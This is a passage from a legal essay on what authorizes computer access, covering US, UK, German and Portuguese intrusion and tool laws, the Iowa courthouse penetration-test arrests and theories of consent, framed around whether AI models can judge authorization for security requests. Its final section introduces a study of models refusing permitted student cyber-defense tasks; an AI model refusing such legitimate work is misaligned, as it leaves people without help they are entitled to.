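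Morris had legitimate accounts at several universities, and the mail and user-lookup services he exploited accepted messages from any computer on the network. He therefore argued that he had at most exceeded his authorized access, which the provision he was charged under did not punish at the time. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, upheld his conviction because he had not used either service in any way related to its "intended function". He had used holes in the programs to get into computers where he had no account, not to send mail or look anyone up. He was sentenced to three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

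No owner had written to Morris to deny him access, and the mail service required no password. The court inferred the limits of his permission from the software's purpose, then looked at what he sent and decided that he had exceeded them. This test gives technique more weight than any other test for unauthorized access.

Explicit permission can still override the intended-function test. A penetration tester who sends the same malformed message to the same mail program with the owner's agreement is not an intruder. A program's intended function is the default when nobody has said anything more specific. The test's weakness is that the function can be hard to determine. Running one's own code on a stranger's machine is clearly outside a mail program's function, but using a program to copy thousands of public web pages is harder to judge, because a website's owner may intend the pages for human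 readers while the software serves them to anyone.

The Fifth Circuit relied on a similar idea to decide the case most like that of the administrator in the five-step session. Michael Thomas ran information technology operations at ClickMotive, a software and web-hosting company in Texas. His duties included network administration and backups, and he had authority to access any data and change any setting. After the company fired a friend of his in the same department, he spent a weekend sabotaging its systems. The court's opinion, *United States of America v. Michael Thomas* (Costa, 2017), lists what Thomas did between Friday evening and Monday morning.

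Thomas deleted 625 files of backup history along with the automated commands for future backups. He destroyed the virtual machine (a simulated computer) that backed up one of the servers. He entered false contact details in the paging system so colleagues would not receive alerts, and set executives' emails to forward to an outside account. He removed employees from the mailing lists through which customers asked for help, and deleted pages from the internal guide staff used to fix problems. He changed a setting so remote access would fail the next time someone rebooted the system. Then he left a resignation letter. The repairs cost the company more than $130,000.

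Most of what Thomas did is also what administrators do, such as deleting files, taking down virtual machines, editing mailing lists and changing authentication settings. He argued in his defense that he had authorization to cause damage, because his job required him to delete data and take systems offline, and the statute calls any such impairment "damage". The rest of his argument came from rulings on access, in which some courts had said that a person acts "without authorization" only if they have no right at all to use the computer.

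The Fifth Circuit assumed that the first part of Thomas's argument was correct, and the government had conceded that some routine administration counts as damage. But Costa rejected the inference that permission to cause some damage is permission to cause any damage. In (a)(5)(A), "without authorization" modifies the damage, not the access, so the offense covers anyone who had "no permission to engage in that particular act of damage". To find the limits of a general authority like Thomas's, Costa looked to the "expected norms of intended use", a phrase from an earlier case that had drawn on *Morris*.

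Costa also thought that the intent requirement would protect innocent employees. Under the broad definition of damage, it protects them very little, because an administrator who clears out old files intends to delete them. The law therefore distinguishes that administrator from Thomas almost entirely by authorization.

Yet ClickMotive had no specific policy on deleting backups, virtual machines or the guide's pages, and prosecutors did not offer the employee handbook at trial. The court inferred the missing permission from other facts. Unlike routine deletions, which free up space, these acts only did harm, and employers rarely permit harm to their own systems. Thomas had disabled the alerts that might have exposed him. He used another employee's credentials to enter the office on Sunday evening, and set remote access to fail after he left. He told the FBI that he had wanted to make things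 harder for his replacement. Two days before the grand jury met, he fled to Brazil, where he stayed for nearly three years. He had also told his friend that he might have broken the law, and named the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act when the friend asked which one.

The court upheld the conviction. Thomas had already served four months in custody, and the trial court added three years of supervised release and ordered him to pay $131,391.21 in restitution.

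The case supports the second premise in one respect. Thomas was convicted because he lacked permission, since an administrator retiring an old backup system might properly issue some of the same commands. But the court inferred this lack of permission largely from his technique, the harm he caused and his motive. An identity check would have found nothing wrong, because Thomas was an employee using administrative rights he had been given. Only a check on the particular job, such as asking whether anyone at ClickMotive wanted its backups destroyed, would have caught him.

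Purpose also mattered in *Thomas*, although it no longer does for access. ClickMotive expected Thomas to use his judgment for the company's benefit, and sabotage fell outside that expectation. *Van Buren*, decided four years later, leaves this reasoning in place because it interprets "exceeds authorized access", a phrase that does not appear in (a)(5)(A). An administrator who destroys the finance folder out of spite can therefore be guilty under the CFAA, while one who copies it to sell may not be. Copying leaves the original complete and available, so it does no damage in the statute's sense.

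### Security research without permission

The CFAA's access offenses can also apply to people who mean well, such as a researcher who tests a stranger's server for a flaw without permission and then reports it. Since May 2022, the Department of Justice has instructed federal prosecutors to decline a case if the evidence shows that the defendant's conduct was, and was meant to be, good-faith security research. The instruction appears in *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, a chapter of the department's manual for prosecutors.

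Department of Justice policy directs prosecutors not to charge researchers who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and who use the findings primarily to make such systems or their users safer. This does not cover people who look for flaws to extort money from the owner, even if they call it research. The department said in its announcement that its policy had never before directed prosecutors not to charge such work.

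Under the policy, a researcher's purpose and care can excuse access that may have lacked permission, but they do not make the research authorized. The reverse happened in *Van Buren*, where permission excused access with a corrupt purpose. Sorting acceptable from unacceptable conduct by authorization alone would therefore give the wrong result in both cases.

The manual also takes a position on the dispute over gates. Prosecutors may charge someone with exceeding authorized access only if code or configuration divides the computer into areas, such as folders or accounts, and the defendant entered an area they were never allowed to enter, whatever the conditions. That unconditional ban may come from a contract or policy, but a public website's terms of service are not enough on their own.

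The department's position on cease-and-desist letters is close to Ohm's. It treats later access as unauthorized once an owner has expressly revoked permission and the recipient has understood this. It also does not require a technical barrier to work, since in real intrusions the technology "all too often" lets the intruder in.

The manual still contained this policy in May 2026, with a last-updated date of May 2022. The department has archived the 2022 announcement under a general notice that archived information may be outdated, but the announcement is only a press release, and prosecutors get their instructions from the manual.

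Still, the policy gives researchers only limited protection. The manual states that it creates no rights that a defendant could enforce in court, and the department can change it without asking Congress. The policy does not bind private companies or state prosecutors, who have their own computer-crime laws. Under the CFAA, a company that spends at least $5,000 within a year investigating and repairing an uninvited test can sue the person who ran it, even if that person had good intentions.

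## Laws that look to purpose, tools or broken security

Computer intrusion generally means acting without permission outside the United States as well. But legislatures and courts differ over which limits on permission matter, and some require further proof, for example that the intruder got past a security measure. Many countries also punish people who make or supply intrusion tools, even if no intrusion has occurred.

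### Purpose and kind of access in the UK

Section 1 of the UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* covers anyone who causes a computer to perform any function with intent to gain access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorized. The offence doesn't require a particular tool, a broken security barrier or successful access. Ormerod and Laird (2021) note in *Computer misuse offences*, an online chapter of their criminal-law textbook, that switching on the computer is enough if the person has the required intent and knowledge.

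Congress never defined "without authorization", but section 17(5) of the UK's Computer Misuse Act defines "unauthorised" access. Access is unauthorized if the person is not entitled to control "access of the kind in question" and has no consent to it from anyone who is. The Act lists four kinds of access: altering or erasing a program or data, copying or moving it, using it, and having the computer output it, for example on a screen. Someone with consent to read a file therefore does not automatically have consent to copy it.

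The definition does not mention purpose, but in 1997 a court had to decide whether purpose mattered. Constable Paul Bignell and a colleague in London's Metropolitan Police wanted information about two cars that belonged to the new boyfriend of Bignell's wife. According to The Independent, they made six checks on the Police National Computer. They made the checks through its operators and had to give a false reason for each one.

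The prosecution argued that the head of the force controlled access and had limited it to police purposes. The officers replied that the Act punishes unauthorized access, not authorized access for an unauthorized purpose. The Divisional Court agreed with the officers (O'Hanlon, 1997, *Access to police computer was authorised*). Mr Justice Astill reasoned that they had authority to use the data and obtain output from it, whatever their reasons. He added that the force could still discipline them, and that prosecutors could have charged them under the data protection law of the time. Twenty-four years later, the US Supreme Court reached the same result on similar facts in *Van Buren*.

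In 1999 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, rejected much of this reasoning. The United States wanted to extradite Allison for allegedly conspiring with a credit analyst at American Express in Florida. The analyst used her access to open customer accounts that nobody had instructed her to work on, and passed on details that her co-conspirators used to forge credit cards and obtain large sums of money. According to SCL's law report *RE Allison; v Bow Street Magistrates’ Court, Ex Parte Allison* (1999), the lower courts had followed *Bignell* and refused to send Allison for extradition on the charges of unauthorized access.

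The Lords held that authority to access one piece of data is not authority to access other data of the same kind. The "kind" in section 17(5) is the kind of access, such as copying, not the kind of record. Lord Hobhouse said that to "control" access means to "authorise and forbid" it, and he expressly rejected the physical sense of being able to operate the computer. The High Court quoted this passage in *Szilard Bellencs v Hungary* (2023).

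An employer in the UK can therefore limit an administrator's authorization without setting up a technical barrier. If a company tells its administrator to stay out of the personnel files and the administrator knowingly opens them anyway, the access is unauthorized even though the account allows it. American courts still disagree about whether such an instruction is enough.

*Allison* did not settle how the law treats someone who opens the right files for the wrong reason, because the analyst in that case had opened the wrong accounts. Lord Hobhouse thought the result in *Bignell* might have been correct on a narrower ground, because the operators who ran the searches had authority to answer requests that officers made in the proper form. The administrator who has permission to copy the finance folder for backups but copies it to sell is therefore a harder case in UK law than the one who reads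 the personnel files.

Purpose can limit permission that the owner never spelled out. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), which Ormerod and Laird summarize, a man used a "mail-bombing" program to send five million emails to his former employer. Anyone who runs a computer that accepts email ordinarily consents to receiving it, but the court held that this implied consent did not cover messages meant to disrupt the system. It suggested considering what the employer would have said if the man had telephoned first to ask. As in *Morris*, the court worked out the limits of an unwritten permission partly from what the defendant sent.

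A bad purpose also raises the penalty. Unauthorized access carries up to two years in prison, or up to five if the person intends to commit or facilitate a serious further offense. Impairing a computer intentionally or recklessly carries up to ten years, and acts that cause or risk serious damage to human welfare or national security can carry a life sentence. All of these offenses require an unauthorized act.

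A good purpose is no defense to the basic offense. In *Coltman* (2018), a health service employee used a colleague's computer to open a file he had no authority to see, and gave the material to a news agency. The Court of Appeal refused to read a public-interest defense into section 1.

### Broken security in Germany

The Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2001), usually called the Budapest Convention, sets minimum standards for computer-crime laws in the countries that join it. Article 2 requires them to criminalize intentional access to a computer system "without right". A country may limit the offense to access gained by "infringing security measures", access with dishonest intent, or access to a system connected to another one.

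The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* on the convention attributes these options to objections from some countries to criminalizing every intrusion, because some intrusions create no danger and others have exposed security weaknesses. It also explains that "without right" can refer to a lack of authority or of any other legal justification. Owners can therefore authorize tests of their own systems, and anyone may visit a site that is open to the public. Using a standard tool to reach a web page is not in itself "without right".

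Section 202a of Germany's Criminal Code requires the offender to have got past security. In an English version from the Council of Europe, it applies to anyone who "unlawfully obtains data" that were not intended for them and were "especially protected against unauthorised access", if they have "circumvented the protection". The maximum penalty is three years in prison.

Suppose a company leaves its finance folder on a web server with no password, and an outsider finds and reads it, knowing the company would object. The outsider may have committed an offense in the UK, where liability depends on consent and knowledge. Under section 202a, the outsider has committed no offense, because the data had no special protection to circumvent.

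The German offense therefore depends on how the person got in as well as whether they had permission. An authorized penetration tester circumvents the same protections as an intruder but commits no crime, because *unbefugt*, the German word translated as "unlawfully", also means "without authorization". Requiring circumvention does little to protect the well-meaning intruders whom critics of the broad offense had in mind, since testing a security measure usually involves getting past it. A requirement of dishonest intent would protect them better.

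### Offenses about tools

An AI model that writes a script for someone else to run is closer to a toolmaker than to an intruder. Laws on toolmakers are older than these models, and the first international attempt at such a law alarmed security specialists.

In 2000, an early draft of the Budapest Convention would have made it an offense to produce or distribute software for breaking into computers. The editorial board of CVE, a public list of known software flaws, wrote a protest, and members from 26 of its 28 organizations voted for the text. *Re: FINAL version of CyberCrime Treaty statement* (Snapp, 2000), an email from an engineer at the company CyberSafe, reproduces it. The board members wrote that administrators, researchers and consultants routinely develop and share programs that exploit known weaknesses because they need them to test their own defenses. They thought it impossible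 to distinguish such programs reliably from criminals' software, and said the two are "often identical."

The board members asked the drafters to delete the software offense because the treaty's articles on intrusion and damage already covered improper use. The argument about AI safeguards is similar, except that an AI company sets the rules instead of a legislature.

The drafters kept the offense, which became Article 6, but narrowed it. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, they debated at length which programs it should cover. Restricting it to programs designed exclusively for crime would have made the offense almost impossible to prove. Covering every program and relying on the defendant's intent alone seemed too broad. They settled on programs "designed or adapted primarily" for committing the convention's offenses, and expected this wording to usually exclude dual-use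 tools.

Besides the program's design, Article 6 requires that the person act without right and intend that somebody use the program for one of those offenses. A separate paragraph excludes tools for "the authorised testing or protection of a computer system". A good testing tool may be designed primarily to break in, so a test of design alone could not exempt it. Countries may opt out of the software offense, but they must still criminalize the sale and distribution of other people's passwords.

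The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, follows the same pattern. It lets countries limit the crime of illegal access to cases where the intruder broke security, and its article on tools exempts authorized testing. It opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025 and takes effect only after forty countries have ratified it.

The UK's tool offense, section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act, depends on the state of mind of the person who makes, supplies or obtains a tool, not on what the tool was designed to do. It covers any "article", which includes any program or data in electronic form, so in principle even a five-line backup script could qualify. Someone who makes or supplies an article is guilty if they intend it for use in an offense under the Act. Since 2015, someone who obtains one for their own use in such an offense is also guilty. *Section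 42*, the official note on that change, quotes a European Union rule that likewise requires criminal intent and a lack of right.

Section 3A contains no exception for authorized testing, but one is largely unnecessary because the offenses the section refers to all require an unauthorized act. A program that its maker intends only for authorized tests therefore falls outside the section.

Suppliers can also be guilty without intending any crime, if they believe the article "is likely to be used" to commit one. The wording does not make clear whether "likely" refers to each recipient or to all of them together. Suppose a company gives a program to 10,000 people and expects one in a thousand to misuse it. It has no reason to think any particular recipient is likely to commit a crime, but it should be nearly certain that someone will. If "likely" refers to all recipients together, the suppliers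 of almost any popular security tool would be at risk.

Germany's section 202c covers people who prepare an offense under section 202a by making, obtaining or distributing passwords or programs whose purpose is to commit it. Because a program has no purpose of its own, researchers feared that prosecutors would infer one from what it could do. In 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court held that a program's suitability for crime is not enough, which leaves ordinary dual-use tools outside the section. But in August 2026 the German informatics society (Gesellschaft für Informatik) complained in *Modernisierung des Computerstrafrechts*, its entry in the parliament's lobbying register, that section 202c still leaves researchers with the difficult task of proving that their work is legitimate.

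### Export controls on intrusion software

A similar dispute arose in export law. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about forty countries that coordinate their export controls, agreed to control products for creating, delivering or operating "intrusion software". Roughly, this is software that evades monitoring or defeats a computer's protections to take or change data, or to make the computer run instructions from outside. The definition describes only technique, so it covers a penetration tester's exploit as well as a spy's.

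In 2015 the US Commerce Department proposed rules to put this into effect. Security researchers objected that they might need a government license to discuss an exploit with a colleague abroad or report a flaw to a foreign software maker. Attackers could keep using the flaw while the license application was pending. The department dropped that version, and in 2017 the Wassenaar countries exempted technical information exchanged to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to incidents.

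The department's 2021 rules include License Exception Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), which allows exporters to send the controlled items to most customers without applying for a license. The exception excludes most government users in countries such as China and Russia. It also does not apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item to affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its information "without authorization" from the system's owner, operator or administrator.

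ACE is closer than any of the criminal laws on tools to the argument's recommendations for AI safeguards, because it considers both the user and permission on the target system. But exporters have to consider these only when a tool's technique puts it on the control list. An ordinary utility for listing accounts is not on the list, so its exporter does not have to consider either. The "reason to know" standard is also much weaker than requiring verified context, because an exporter must not ignore warning signs but does not have to see the target's written consent.

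### Researchers without an invitation

An exception for authorized testing does not protect researchers who work without authorization. As of August 2026, the UK had no statutory protection for these researchers. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, said in December 2025 that the government was looking at a defense for them.

Germany came closer to changing its law. In November 2024 the Bundesministerium der Justiz (2024), the federal justice ministry, published a draft meant to separate security research clearly from crime and to raise the penalties for serious attacks, such as attacks on critical infrastructure. Under the draft, access would not count as *unbefugt* if the researcher meant to find a security flaw and report it to someone responsible, and the access was necessary to find it. heise's *The new cybercriminal law*, an analysis on a German technology news site, explains that the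 ministry deliberately left section 202c unchanged because the exemption would also cover preparing such research.

The German ministry's draft would have counted a good purpose as authorization, even if the owner had never heard of the researcher. The US Department of Justice instead tells prosecutors not to charge good-faith researchers, but does not call their access authorized. The German approach protects researchers more firmly, but it stretches the meaning of authorization.

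The draft did not become law. The next coalition promised "legal certainty for IT security research", and the head of Germany's federal cybersecurity agency has called for reform, according to heise's *Hacker Paragraph*. In an August 2026 paper, the Gesellschaft für Informatik (2026) still objected that sections 202a to 202c prevent outsiders from reporting flaws responsibly, just as EU law is about to require companies to report them.

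A Portuguese decree-law of December 2025 exempts researchers from punishment if they seek only to find flaws that they did not create and to improve security by disclosing them. They must not profit beyond their normal pay, must report what they find without delay, and must do no more than is needed to find the flaw. The exemption does not cover techniques such as denial-of-service attacks, phishing, stealing passwords and installing malware. The law can therefore treat two researchers differently because of the techniques they used, even if both have the same good purpose and neither has permission.

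The second premise holds up well as a claim about what the crime of intrusion requires, since all these countries make a lack of permission or right part of it. The premise is weaker as a claim that only permission matters, because a German prosecutor must also prove that the intruder circumvented a protection, and a Portuguese researcher can intrude without permission and go unpunished. The tool offenses support the premise indirectly, because they apply only to people whose intentions or beliefs involve someone's unauthorized act. But a supplier's liability depends on what the supplier intended or believed, and none of these offenses requires suppliers to verify a customer's permission before providing an ordinary tool.

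## Who can authorize access, and how far permission reaches

Laws against computer intrusion depend on permission but provide little guidance on who can give it. The UK's Computer Misuse Act, for example, does not explain what entitles someone to control access. In an authorization, a *giver* permits a *receiver* to carry out an *action* on a *system* during a *period*. The action, system and period make up its scope. In the five-step session, the company, acting through its finance department, permits the administrator to back up finance files on two servers for as long as the arrangement lasts. If any one of the five terms is wrong, the permission does not cover the act.

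### Consent in surgery and on computers

Philosophers of law describe consent as a power to change what other people may do. Hurd (1996), in *The Moral Magic of Consent*, compared it to promising, except that a promise creates obligations for the person who makes it, while consent creates rights for others. Hurd (2005), in *Was the Frog Prince Sexually Molested?*, observed that a dinner party would be a trespass without the host's consent. The guests walk in and sit down just as trespassers might, so the difference is the host's consent rather than their technique.

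Surgery is a closer parallel to administration because it also takes skill and can do great harm. Without the patient's consent, an operation is usually battery, which is roughly the legal wrong of touching someone who has not agreed to it. *Common Law Battery*, an overview of medical cases, explains that a patient can sue over the wrong procedure, the wrong part of the body, or the right procedure by a provider she had not agreed to. She does not have to prove any physical injury. Each of the five terms can fail in surgery much as it can on a computer:

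| Term | Failure in surgery | Failure on a computer |
|---|---|---|
| Giver | A neighbor signs the form for an adult who could have signed it | A tenant hires a tester to attack the landlord's network |
| Receiver | A surgeon the patient never agreed to performs the operation | A friend of the tester uses the tester's login |
| System | The surgeon operates on the wrong knee | A mistyped address sends the test to another company's server |
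| Action | The surgeon removes an organ after the patient agreed only to an examination | A tester hired to find flaws deletes a database |
| Period | The patient withdraws consent the night before | The tester logs in a week after the contract ends |

The parallel with medical consent is weakest on who gives permission. An adult patient normally decides about their own body, but a computer may have an owner, a tenant, an operator and thousands of people whose data it holds. Property law, contracts and a company's internal rules have to settle which of them can refuse access, because the theory of consent does not.

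Theories of consent also fit organizations badly. Alexander (2014), in *The Ontology of Consent*, argues that consent is a mental state, the waiving of one's objection to an act, and that outward signs are only evidence of it. Renzo (2022), in *Defective Normative Powers*, describes a rival view that people must also communicate the waiver, or at least try to. But a company has no mind. It gives permission through employees whose jobs entitle them to give it, and two of those employees can sincerely disagree about what the company has permitted.

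### The Iowa courthouse

In 2019 the administrators of Iowa's state courts hired the security company Coalfire Labs to test the courts' computers and buildings. Shortly after midnight on September 11, two Coalfire employees, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn, found an unlocked door at the Dallas County courthouse. KrebsOnSecurity's *Iowa Prosecutors Drop Charges Against Men Hired to Test Their Security* (2020) describes how they let the door lock, then opened it by slipping a plastic cutting board through a crack. An alarm went off, and they waited for the police.

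The testers later described the night in a court filing, *Plaintiffs' Statement of Facts in Resistance to Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). They showed the deputies their driver's licenses and a letter of authorization signed by three state court employees. A sergeant phoned one of the three, Andrew Shirley, who said he thought the letter covered the situation. The deputies told the men they could leave. Then Sheriff Chad Leonard arrived, told them the building belonged to the county, not the courts, and ordered their arrest.

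The two men spent about 20 hours in jail, accused of burglary and possessing burglary tools. A magistrate set bond at $50,000 each and later said nobody had told her the state had hired them. The county attorney reduced the charges to trespass and dropped them in January 2020. The men sued the county and the sheriff. Their lawyer announced in *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard* (Diaz, 2026) that the defendants had agreed in January 2026 to pay them $600,000. The announcement called the affair a "turf war" between the sheriff and the state's judicial branch.

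The testers regard the settlement as confirmation that their work was authorized. The settlement is strong evidence that the county did not want to defend the arrest before a jury, but it does not resolve whether the state's courts had the power to permit a break-in at a county building.

Leonard raised two different objections. At the courthouse, he denied that the courts could give permission at all. He later told the security news site The Daily Swig, in *Red teamers exonerated*, that the men had gone "outside the scope of their contract". If the courts had no power over the building, the contract could not have authorized any entry, however closely the testers followed it. The scope objection assumes that the courts had that power and that the testers exceeded what the courts had agreed to.

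A law firm that the courts hired to investigate could not fully determine whether the courts had the authority to permit entry. The Associated Press (2019) reported that, according to the firm, the courts appeared to control security in their own areas of county courthouses, but this control might not extend beyond the courtrooms, jury rooms and judges' chambers. The courts may therefore have been able to authorize entry to a courtroom but not to the hallway leading to it.

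Coalfire's chief executive, Tom McAndrew, told KrebsOnSecurity that the company had not known that the state owned some things and the county owned others. A contractor in Iowa may have to find out who owns what. The law firm Fredrikson's *Annual Review of Significant Iowa Construction Law Cases* describes a ruling that a county auditor could not bind the county to a contract without its board's formal approval. The court emphasized that anyone contracting with a government is on notice of the limits on its officials' authority. The case was a payment dispute, not a criminal case, but it shows that an official may sign a contract without having the authority to do so.

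The scope was also in dispute. According to the testers' filing, the contract allowed lockpicking, and KrebsOnSecurity reported that it forbade forcing doors open. Leonard thought opening the door with a tool broke that rule. He said the permitted hours were 6 a.m. to 6 p.m., while Raccoon Valley Radio reported 7 a.m. to 7 p.m. According to the filing, the phrase "during the day and evening" meant 6 p.m. to 6 a.m.

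Even the state, Coalfire's client, was unsure what it had bought. It at first said it had hired the company only to test electronic access to court records, but a separate Associated Press (2019) report noted that the $75,000 contract described a physical penetration test. The investigators found ambiguous language and misunderstandings, but no deception by either side.

According to *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, consent is valid only if people understand what they are being asked to consent to. If this requirement were applied strictly to organizations, testers could lose their permission because a client had misread its own contract. Contract law usually avoids that result by holding people to what they sign, so testers can rely on the text. Ambiguous text, as in Iowa, gives them less protection.

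### When two parties must agree

Control over a computer network is often split, as it was at the courthouse, between one party that owns the machines and another that controls the data on them. In December 2008 the social networking company Power Ventures offered $100 to each of the first hundred people who brought a hundred friends to its site. Facebook users who clicked "Yes, I do!" let the company spread the offer through their accounts. On December 1 Facebook sent Power Ventures a cease-and-desist letter, and then blocked its IP address. Power Ventures switched addresses and continued.

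In *Facebook, Inc. v. Steven Vachani* (2016), usually called *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, the Ninth Circuit held that users' clicks had at first given Power Ventures at least arguable permission. Once Facebook sent the cease-and-desist letter, the same conduct was access without authorization under the CFAA. The users still agreed and the technique was much the same, but Power Ventures also needed Facebook's permission, which Facebook had withdrawn.

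The judges compared Facebook to a bank. If someone borrows a friend's key to a safe-deposit box and arrives with a shotgun, the bank can ban that person, and the friend's permission does not override the ban. The shotgun makes the ban seem reasonable, but the judges did not ask whether Facebook had an equally good reason. Under their rule, a platform can therefore also shut out a competitor that its users have invited.

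Facebook did have to make its refusal clear. The judges wrote that neither getting around an address block nor breaking a website's terms of use would be enough by itself. A blocked visitor, they reasoned, might not know that the owner had withdrawn permission. The ruling still stands. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, notes that the August 2026 decision on Perplexity's agent did not overturn it, though some had hoped it would.

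A company that rents servers from a cloud provider can let a tester attack the company's own software and data, but the provider owns the hardware, and other customers may be using the same machines. Large providers generally publish rules that let customers test their own rented systems but typically forbid tests that could affect other customers, such as flooding a server with traffic. A tester who floods the server anyway has the customer's permission but not the provider's.

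Testers do not always check that a customer controls the systems it asks them to test. McAndrew said Coalfire would typically accept a list of internet addresses from a client's chief security officer as sufficient authorization to test them. But cloud providers reassign addresses, so an officer using an old list may authorize an attack on a system that now belongs to someone else.

### Permission written in advance

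Testers and their clients try to prevent such disputes with two documents. One is the rules of engagement, which set out the scope in detail. In Iowa, they listed DeMercurio and Wynn as the testers, specified the buildings and permitted methods, and limited the work to September 8 through 13. For a test over a network, the rules usually list addresses and accounts, the techniques the client forbids, and what to do with any personal data the testers find.

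The letter of authorization is a shorter document that testers can show anyone who catches them. The Iowa letter described the job and gave the names and mobile numbers of state employees who could confirm it. The testers needed it because the client did not want the local police to know about the test beforehand. But one of the listed contacts did not answer the deputies' calls, and another said he did not think the testers had permission for physical intrusions, according to an Ars Technica account that KrebsOnSecurity quotes.

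Neither document can give the client more authority than it already has. Chris Nickerson, founder of a testing company, told KrebsOnSecurity that the industry lacked a good standard for reminding newcomers to ask whether the city, the state and the building's owner all agreed. Iowa's Supreme Court responded to the arrests by requiring court administrators to consult local officials about such tests and have a lawyer review every contract. It also banned physical break-ins and after-hours entry by testers.

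A *bug bounty* is an organization's public offer to pay people who find and report flaws in its systems. It can authorize strangers in advance, because the permission covers nearly anyone who follows the published terms. These terms typically list the websites or programs that people may test, and forbid acts such as disrupting the service or copying more customer data than needed to prove the flaw. Many organizations also promise to treat research within the terms as authorized. The permission usually lasts until the organization changes or withdraws the offer.

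Under a bug bounty, a researcher can have permission even though the organization has never heard of them. Checking the target and method against the bounty's terms would answer most of the question of permission, and checking the researcher's identity would add little. A bounty covers only systems the organization has the right to open to testing, so a flaw in a supplier's server may be out of scope even if it exposes the organization's own data.

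### Actual permission and reasonable belief

Some people act without permission but have good reason to think they have it. Hurd discusses an 1891 case, *O'Brien v. Cunard Steamship Co.*, in which a woman joined a line of immigrants receiving smallpox vaccinations. She held out her arm without realizing she was about to get an injection, and the doctor reasonably took this as consent. Hurd thinks the law may properly acquit the doctor, but only because the doctor had an excuse. The woman had not consented, so the injection still violated her rights.

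Suppose a fraudster poses as a company's head of security and uses a convincing forged letter to hire a penetration tester. The tester breaks in and sends the fraudster a list of flaws. The tester probably lacks the knowledge or intent that the UK and US offenses require. But the company never agreed to the test, and the fraudster now knows its network's weaknesses. The tester's reasonable belief that the test was authorized affects how much to blame them, but the company's safety depends on whether it actually gave permission.

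Conversely, someone might attack a website without knowing that its bounty terms allow the test. Hurd argues that people who act despite doubts about consent, and turn out to have had it, should be held responsible for an attempt at most. By that reasoning, this attacker meant to do wrong but did not wrong the website's owner. This reasoning would rarely help a thief, since bounty terms usually require people to report what they find and forbid misusing it.

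A script can keep running after the permission to run it has ended. If a tester schedules a nightly task during a contract that ends on Friday, the task may run again on Saturday. The tester's permission covered scheduling the task, but not what it does on Saturday. A tester who left it running on purpose is much more to blame than one who forgot to remove it, but either way the company has an unwanted program on its server.

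When an administrator resigns on Friday, their personal permission to log in ends. The nightly backup still runs on Saturday, but it is now the company's task on its own server, and the company presumably wants it to continue. In *LVRC Holdings v. Brekka*, the Ninth Circuit found that an employee who emailed himself company documents had not violated the CFAA because he still had access at the time, but said that logging in after he left would have been a violation.

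An owner who would have agreed but was never asked has not given permission. Suppose the administrator in the five-step session finds finance files on a third server and backs those up too. If the finance department had already decided that it wanted every server backed up but forgot to mention it, Alexander's theory implies that it had consented, while the rival view implies that it had not, because nobody tried to tell the administrator. Renzo would call this a defective form of consent, which can leave the administrator owing an explanation or an apology. But if the department had never considered the third server, it did not consent under any of these accounts, even if it would have said yes.

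In law and medicine, people sometimes act on what someone would have wanted, as when doctors treat an unconscious patient in an emergency. The administrator had less reason to guess, because they could have messaged the finance department. An administrator who finds an attack under way at night and cannot reach anyone has a better case for acting first.

Someone who uses stolen credentials, like the stranger in the five-step session, was never given permission. A password that someone shares willingly can raise the same problem. Fenwick's *The Ninth Circuit Holds That Accessing a Website After Receiving a Cease & Desist Letter Is a Violation of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* describes the case of David Nosal, who used his former assistant's password after his old employer had revoked his own access. The Ninth Circuit upheld his conviction because only the employer, not the assistant, could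 let him back in. The two women at the debt-collection firm, whom the Third Circuit cleared, also shared a password, but both were still employees.

Hurd argues that coerced consent is not consent, so an administrator who types a password at gunpoint has not authorized access.

### What a check has to establish

Checking an identity establishes only one of the five terms, who the receiver is. In Iowa the deputies checked the testers' identities by reading their driver's licenses to a dispatcher. They also read the letter and phoned one of its signers, and according to the filing's timeline they were satisfied about thirteen minutes after the men came out of the building. The sheriff decided in less than a minute that the deputies were wrong. He and the deputies disagreed about who could authorize entry to the courthouse and on what terms, not about who the testers were, which nobody doubted.

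Permission can also change from job to job even though the person's identity stays the same. A month after a company vets a tester, that tester may have a different client, a different list of servers and an expired contract.

Some other terms of a permission are easier to check than who gave it. A client can show that it controls a server by putting a code of the tester's choosing on it. This catches mistyped addresses, but an intruder who had already taken over the server could place the code too. Dates and addresses are easy to compare with a contract if the contract is genuine and clear. But the signer's authority may depend on internal rules that an outsider has never seen.

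Most permissions are far less contentious than the one in Iowa. In *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026), the testers recall that a state trooper found them in the state's Judicial Branch Building during the same assignment, verified their authorization and let them continue. The courts' control of that building was much clearer.

When the evidence is incomplete, the result can depend on who has to prove permission. American law has not settled that question even for battery. Geisinger notes in *Does Saying “Yes” Always Make It Right?* that the latest Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of the law, leaves open whether the absence of consent is part of the wrong or consent is a defense. Under the CFAA's access offenses, lack of authorization is part of the crime, so prosecutors must prove it. An AI company that requires proof of permission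 before its model will help puts the burden on the user. The administrator in the five-step session might be unable to provide that proof if the finance department had asked for the backups in a hallway conversation.

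## What an AI model can tell from the request

An administrator who cannot prove that the finance department asked for a backup can still say so in the prompt. If models could rely on such statements, the argument's third premise, that a request does not reveal whether the act is authorized, would be false. A model might also learn something from the task itself or the system the user wants to work on. Three studies from 2026 give some idea of how much.

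### Requests from a student contest

In the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, teams of students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Campbell and colleagues studied 2,390 requests from the contest for AI help with tasks such as analyzing malware and setting up firewalls. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta. The students had permission for this work, so Campbell and colleagues treat every refusal as a mistake.

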